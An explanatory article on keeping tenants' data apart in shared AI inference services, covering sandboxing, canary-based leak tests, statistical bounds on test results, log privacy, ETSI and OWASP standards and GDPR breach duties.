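In September 2024, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in its container toolkit. The toolkit checked a file and used it a moment later, and a specially prepared container image could exploit the gap to reach the host's files. The fix was incomplete, so NVIDIA issued another in February 2025 under CVE-2025-23359. In July 2025 it disclosed CVE-2025-23266, in which a privileged helper program on the host accepted settings from the container's image, including one that could make it run an attacker's code. NVIDIA rated the September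 2024 and July 2025 flaws 9.0 out of 10 for severity. Wiz, the security company that reported them, advised providers not to rely on containers alone to separate tenants.

These attacks require a container image that the attacker has prepared. Customers who rent GPU containers usually bring their own images, so a malicious customer could supply one directly. A dispatcher whose assistant runs Python in the provider's image can't replace that image, but code in the container might still exploit a flaw in the kernel.

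A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. If each tenant's containers run inside the tenant's own virtual machine, code that escapes through the toolkit reaches only that machine. An attacker would need another flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machines, to reach a different tenant. Firecracker, an open-source program from AWS, can start a small virtual machine in about an eighth of a second, with about 5 megabytes of overhead plus the memory for its kernel. For 1,000 sandboxes, the overhead is about 5 gigabytes plus kernel memory, while separate hosts would require 1,000 mostly idle computers.

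Some services run many tenants' code inside one operating system process, which is a weaker barrier than containers. Cloudflare Workers does this to start quickly. eSecurity Planet's *Researchers Use Remote Spectre Attack to Leak JWT From Cloudflare Worker* reports that researchers extracted a login token from such a shared process by measuring traces the processor had left in its cache.

The known faults affect the arrangements differently:

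| Arrangement | Flaw in the container toolkit | Unwiped disk blocks | Writable package store | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers on a shared host | Can expose other tenants | Exposed | Exposed | Very little |
| A small virtual machine for each tenant | Stays within the tenant's machine | Exposed if the machines share a disk pool | Exposed | Memory for extra kernels |
| A separate host for each tenant | Stays within the tenant's host | Exposed only if the host or its storage changes hands | Exposed | Idle hardware |

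Small virtual machines are a sensible default for running code that users or models write. The provider should create a new one for each session and destroy it afterwards, so that a program can't leave anything behind for the next user. Separate hosts may suit a law firm whose clients demand them. But if the firm's host and another customer's can both write to the same package store, a program on one can still leave a message for a program on the other.

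## Testing for leaks, and what standards ask

A provider can add ownership checks at every stage and still not know whether the whole service keeps the law firm and the freight company apart. To find out, its engineers first need to define separation precisely. What one tenant sees should not depend on another tenant's secrets, a requirement that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer formalised in 1982 as noninterference.

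Let a be the law firm's secrets, b everything the freight company sends, and O(a, b) everything the freight company sees in return. The property is

O(a, b) = O(a′, b) for all a, a′ and b

Replacing the law firm's contract with a different one would not change what the dispatcher sees on the screen. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Each possible reply therefore has to be just as likely under either contract.

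### Why exact independence is hard to reach

The dispatcher sees the speed of a reply as well as its text. If the solicitor submits a contract of 50,000 tokens instead of 500, the shared engine has more work and the dispatcher's reply slows down slightly. Timing reveals more when users share a prefix cache. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (obormot, 2026) reports that cached text can be 10 to 40 times faster to process.

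To remove the effect of load on speed, a provider would have to slow everyone to the speed users get when the system is busy. With Kimi K2.6, Cloudflare would have to limit every user to 34 tokens a second, the speed each gets when 64 share the system, even though a person using it alone could get 125. Separate physical servers also remove most of the effect, but NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* describes them as the most expensive option.

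Engineers therefore usually test a weaker requirement, that replies never contain another tenant's data and that timing differences stay below a chosen limit. To check the replies, they can run the same test twice, changing the secrets in the law firm's documents but keeping the documents' length and arrival time the same. The load is then nearly equal in both runs, so if a secret turns up in the freight company's reply, a difference in load isn't the reason.

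### Planting canary strings

A canary string is a unique planted text whose appearance in another tenant's output reveals a leak. tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure* (2026) observes that most teams check whether a tenant can find its own documents, but almost none check whether it can find another tenant's. The article recommends planting a distinctive document as one tenant and searching for it while logged in as another, before every release that touches retrieval settings. Written as a program, the test might be:

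```python
canary = random_code(16)
question = "What is the gate code for the Halden warehouse?"

law_firm.upload(f"The gate code for the Halden warehouse is {canary}.")
assert canary in law_firm.ask(question)
assert canary not in freight_company.ask(question)
```

The first `assert` confirms that the law firm can find its own canary. Without this check, the test would pass even if the upload failed, because there would be nothing to leak. The question must not contain the canary, since the model might repeat it. The real test should also ignore spaces, hyphens and capitalization when it looks for the canary, because a model may reformat it.

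Engineers should plant a different canary in each place where data can sit, such as the session history, the document index, the agent's memory and the answer cache, so that a leaked canary shows which part failed. They should also break a test copy of the service on purpose, for example by removing the tenant filter, and confirm that the test detects the leak.

Canaries are less reliable for detecting leaks from leftover GPU memory, because the model may paraphrase or ignore what it reads there. In a test copy of the engine, developers can instead fill every released block with NaN ("not a number"). A request that reads a slot it never wrote then produces a ruined reply, whatever the old text was. This can also raise false alarms in engines that read a whole block and then give the unused slots a weight of zero, because zero times NaN is still NaN. Filling the blocks with a very large ordinary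 number avoids these false alarms.

### Load, cancellation and size limits

A quiet test with one request at a time would have missed many of the leaks of recent years. cside describes the usual cause as a small mistake in the reuse of a shared object, which heavy load or a cancelled request then triggers. The canary test therefore has to run again under awkward conditions:

| Condition | What the test does | Fault it can reveal |
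|---|---|---|
| Borrowed identifier | The freight company requests the law firm's conversation by number | A missing ownership check |
| Identical question | Both tenants type the same words | An answer cache that ignores the tenant |
| Load | Both tenants send hundreds of requests at once | Swapped replies, or settings that requests share |
| Cancellation | The law firm cancels at random moments while the freight company keeps sending | Late writes, or replies left on a connection |
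| Time-out | One server or tool responds too slowly | Memory that the engine reuses too early |
| Size | Prompts just below, at and just above each limit | Over-long prompts that the engine mishandles |

Limits deserve attention in testing because programs often switch to different code there. In the GLM-5.3 leak at Cloudflare, the important prompt lengths were 681,279, 681,280 and 681,281 tokens, around the limit of what the prefill memory could hold. An outside tester wouldn't have known that limit, since it depended on the memory left over after loading the model. The provider's engineers can read such limits from the running engine and generate the three test sizes automatically.

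A service may have six limits to test, such as upload size, block size, context length, cache size, reply length and the number of search results. Testing each at three sizes takes 18 tests, but testing every combination takes 3⁶, or 729. Running each combination normally, under load and with cancellations brings the total to 2,187. Software could still run that many tests overnight, except that the longest prompts need a lot of GPU time.

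The test also has to check the text of the replies, which Cloudflare's tests before the GLM-5.3 launch did not do. A thorough tester puts markers at the start, middle and end of the freight company's own document and asks the model for all three. A missing marker shows that the model didn't receive the whole document, even if the leftover memory contained no canary.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

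Suppose each test has the same probability p of leaking, and the tests are independent. The probability that n tests in a row are clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 10,000 tests with no leaks, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 0.03%.

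At ten million requests a day, a leak rate of 0.03% would mean 3,000 leaks a day. To bound the rate at one in a billion, the engineers would need three billion clean tests, which would take nine and a half years at ten tests a second. Testing is good at finding common leaks, but for very rare ones a provider has to rely more on checks inside the engine, such as comparing the blocks written with the blocks reserved.

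The bound also holds only if the test detects every leak. If a leaked document appears in the reply only half the time, the bound doubles to 6/n. Repeating the same request 10,000 times can be even more misleading, because if the service stores the first answer and returns it the other 9,999 times, the engineers have tested the model only once.

The bound covers only the kinds of request that the engineers tested. The GLM-5.3 fault could not appear with prompts of a few thousand tokens, so even a million of them would have missed it. Copying real traffic doesn't solve this if long prompts are rare. If one request in a million is over-long, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one. Deliberately testing long prompts works much better. If half of them leaked, testing five would have a 97% chance of exposing the fault.

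It is more honest to give a separate bound for each kind of request. For an invented set of 10,000 clean tests:

| Kind of request | Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 9,000 | 0.03% |
| Short prompt, cancelled | 900 | 0.3% |
| Prompt longer than the cache | 100 | 3% |
| Prompt longer than the cache, cancelled | 0 | None |

The numbers are uneven partly because long prompts cost more to run. A hundred prompts of 700,000 tokens contain 70 million tokens, while 9,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens contain 9 million. A team with a fixed budget will be tempted to run the cheaper, shorter tests and report the total number of tests.

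### Telling a real leak from invented text

When a user reports seeing a stranger's data, the provider has to consider whether the model made it up. Language models easily generate a plausible patient, invoice or contract, with names that may belong to real people, so confident wording and realistic detail are weak evidence of a leak.

In tests, a canary, which is a random code planted in one account, helps show whether a model has leaked text or made it up. A code of 16 random characters from an alphabet of 32 has 2⁸⁰ possible values, about 10²⁴, so a model will practically never invent the right one. If the code appears in another account, there may still be an innocent explanation, because a tester may have pasted it there by mistake or the provider may have trained a model on old test data. Using new canaries in every run and recording when and where each was planted helps to exclude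 both.

Real customers' documents rarely contain canaries, so investigators need logs. The passage identifiers that OWASP recommends logging also let an investigator distinguish a fabricated answer from one that a retrieved document supplied. Suppose the dispatcher reports a reply that quotes a lease:

- If the log shows that a law firm passage entered the prompt, retrieval leaked it.
- If the prompt contained only the freight company's passages, but the words match a law firm document, the fault is more likely in the engine, a cache or a connection.
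- If the words match nothing that any tenant stored or sent, the model probably invented them.

A missing match proves little if the provider has already deleted the original text. A hash of a whole passage also fails to match a reply that quotes only part of it. One solution is to hash every run of eight consecutive words and keep the hashes divisible by 16. The dispatcher's 9,112-token prompt has about 6,500 words, so the log would keep roughly 400 hashes, or about 3 kilobytes at 8 bytes each. A reply that copies 60 words in a row contains 53 such runs, and the chance that the log holds at least one of them is about 97%. If the model translates or summarises the lease, there may be no match.

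### Scanning replies before they go out

A provider can also check every live reply for leaks. The simplest scanner uses pattern matching to find data such as card numbers, email addresses and access keys. It works reasonably well for data with a fixed form, but it can't determine who owns the data. A reply to a dispatcher may properly contain ten customers' addresses, and the scanner can't distinguish them from an eleventh that belongs to the law firm's client.

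secops.qa's *Defend Multi-Tenant AI at Scale*, from a company that sells monitoring services, warns that tools which look for structured patterns cannot detect leaks in ordinary prose. The company has an interest in saying so, but the detectors that decide which cached text to share have the same weakness.

Comparing replies with other tenants' word hashes catches some copied prose, but it also flags standard clauses that appear in thousands of contracts. The scanner should therefore ignore runs of words that many tenants share. False alarms are as much of a problem here as with input checks. At ten million replies a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would leave staff with 1,000 to review each day.

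Canaries, which are fake documents planted in live traffic, produce almost no false alarms, but they catch a leak only if the leaked data includes one. If canaries had made up 0.1% of the leftover data in GPU memory, and each of the 155 leaking GLM-5.3 replies had exposed one random item, the chance of seeing at least one canary would have been about 14%. At 2% of the data, the chance would have been 96%, but the provider would have been using about a fiftieth of that memory for canaries.

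Scanning also delays the reply a little. Services usually send text as the model produces it, so a scanner that looks for a 16-character code has to hold back the last 15 characters in case the next one completes the code. A scanner that looks for a copied paragraph has to hold back much more.

### The privacy cost of logs

Full logs of prompts and replies make investigations much easier, but they also put every tenant's confidential text in one more place, where an employee or attacker with access to the log could read it without a leak in the engine. A million requests a day, each the size of the dispatcher's, would add about 36 gigabytes of text daily, or more than a terabyte a month.

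The *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, suggests that a chatbot's operator log timestamps, session numbers and response times. It advises against storing full prompts or replies unless they are anonymised or explicitly needed for troubleshooting. In the guide's example, the operator encrypts the log, restricts who may read it and keeps it for one year.

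Hashes are safer than text, but an attacker can still recover some values by guessing. If a log contains the plain hash of an eight-digit account number, a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try all 100 million possibilities in a tenth of a second. The provider should mix a secret key into each hash, store the key separately from the log and destroy it when the retention period ends.

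A reasonable compromise is to keep records of owners, identifiers and keyed hashes for months, and full text for a few days at most. When someone reports a leak, the provider should suspend automatic deletion, which OWASP calls a forensic hold. If Cloudflare had kept full text for seven days, the text from about the first six days of the GLM-5.3 leak would have been deleted by the time it declared the incident.

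### What ETSI requires

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a European standard with 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It is not a law, but a customer can require compliance with it in a contract. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

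In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. These provisions bear most directly on input checks and leaks:

| Provision | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Shall |
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Address the security risks of each new or changed setting | Shall |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs when designing the model, and again after certain revisions | Shall |
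| 5.2.2-1 | Evaluate access control and identify measures to secure interfaces, models and data | Shall |
| 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2 | Test security before release, and test the system before deployment | Shall |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Use independent security testers | Should |
| 5.4.2-1 | Log system and user actions | Shall |
| 5.4.2-2 | Analyse the logs for breaches and unexpected behaviour | Should |

The wording is broad enough for provision 5.1.2-2 to cover the GLM-5.3 fault in principle, because a service that answers an over-long prompt with leftover memory has not withstood an unexpected input. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 fits even better, because the fault began with a context limit larger than the available memory. But the standard doesn't set a number of tests or a leak rate, or say which inputs count as unexpected.

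The guide, published in May 2025 for an earlier version of the requirements, gives examples for four kinds of organisation, including one that runs a chatbot and one that offers a large model to customers. For unexpected inputs, it recommends analysing threats and linking each protection to test cases. Most of its examples concern deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, not accidentally damaged files.

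The examples for provision 5.2.1-4.1, in clause 6.5.6, are also fairly thin. The chatbot's operator cleans incoming prompts to reduce prompt injection. The large model's provider adds input cleaning to its safety filters and scans its training text for bias, offensive language and duplicates. The guide usefully extends the provision to inputs received while the service is running, but the examples don't cover types, ranges, lengths or array shapes.

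For access control, the guide recommends giving permissions according to people's roles, which alone doesn't separate the dispatchers of two rival companies.

None of the standard's provisions mentions tenants, and neither do the guide's examples for these three design and access provisions. The standard would require a provider that lists leaks between tenants in its threat analysis to manage that risk. A provider that overlooks the risk could complete much of the paperwork without ever testing from a second tenant's account. This gap exists partly because the standard also covers AI systems with a single customer. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that ETSI was still developing the method for assessing conformity, and a tenant test would fit well in that method.

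### More specific guidance

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 requirements, each meant to be testable. It has separate chapters on input validation, access control, and the security of memory and vector databases. Its three levels range from basic protections for every AI system to advanced ones for uses such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least the second level for most production systems.

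The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) list tenant isolation, logging and identity controls among the things an auditor should examine. A provider of a shared service could use ETSI's standard as the general framework and take detailed tests from these more specific documents. A customer comparing providers should ask to see the tenant isolation test itself, including the request types, the number of runs and the results.

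### When a provider has to tell people

A leak between tenants can also create legal duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach to include accidental disclosure, so a late write in GPU memory can count as a breach even if nobody attacked the service.

The law firm usually decides why and how its clients' data is used, which makes it the "controller", while the AI provider is a "processor" that works on its behalf. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. Under the GDPR as adopted in 2016, the controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must generally also tell the people affected. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to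 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches. American states have their own laws, with different definitions and deadlines.

A provider can't wait to report a breach until it has fully explained it. The GDPR lets a controller send information in stages, so the law firm can report the breach first and add the number of people affected later. The firm also has to document breaches it doesn't report. Reporting is much easier if logs record the owner of each cached item or retrieved passage, because the provider can then tell the law firm which clients to contact instead of warning every customer.

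The GDPR protects only personal data. If leaked business secrets, such as a price list or a takeover plan, identify no individual, the provider may have no duty under the GDPR to tell anyone. ETSI recommends that providers support users during and after an incident and agree on the procedure in their contracts. The freight company may learn that its prices leaked only if its contract requires the provider to notify it.
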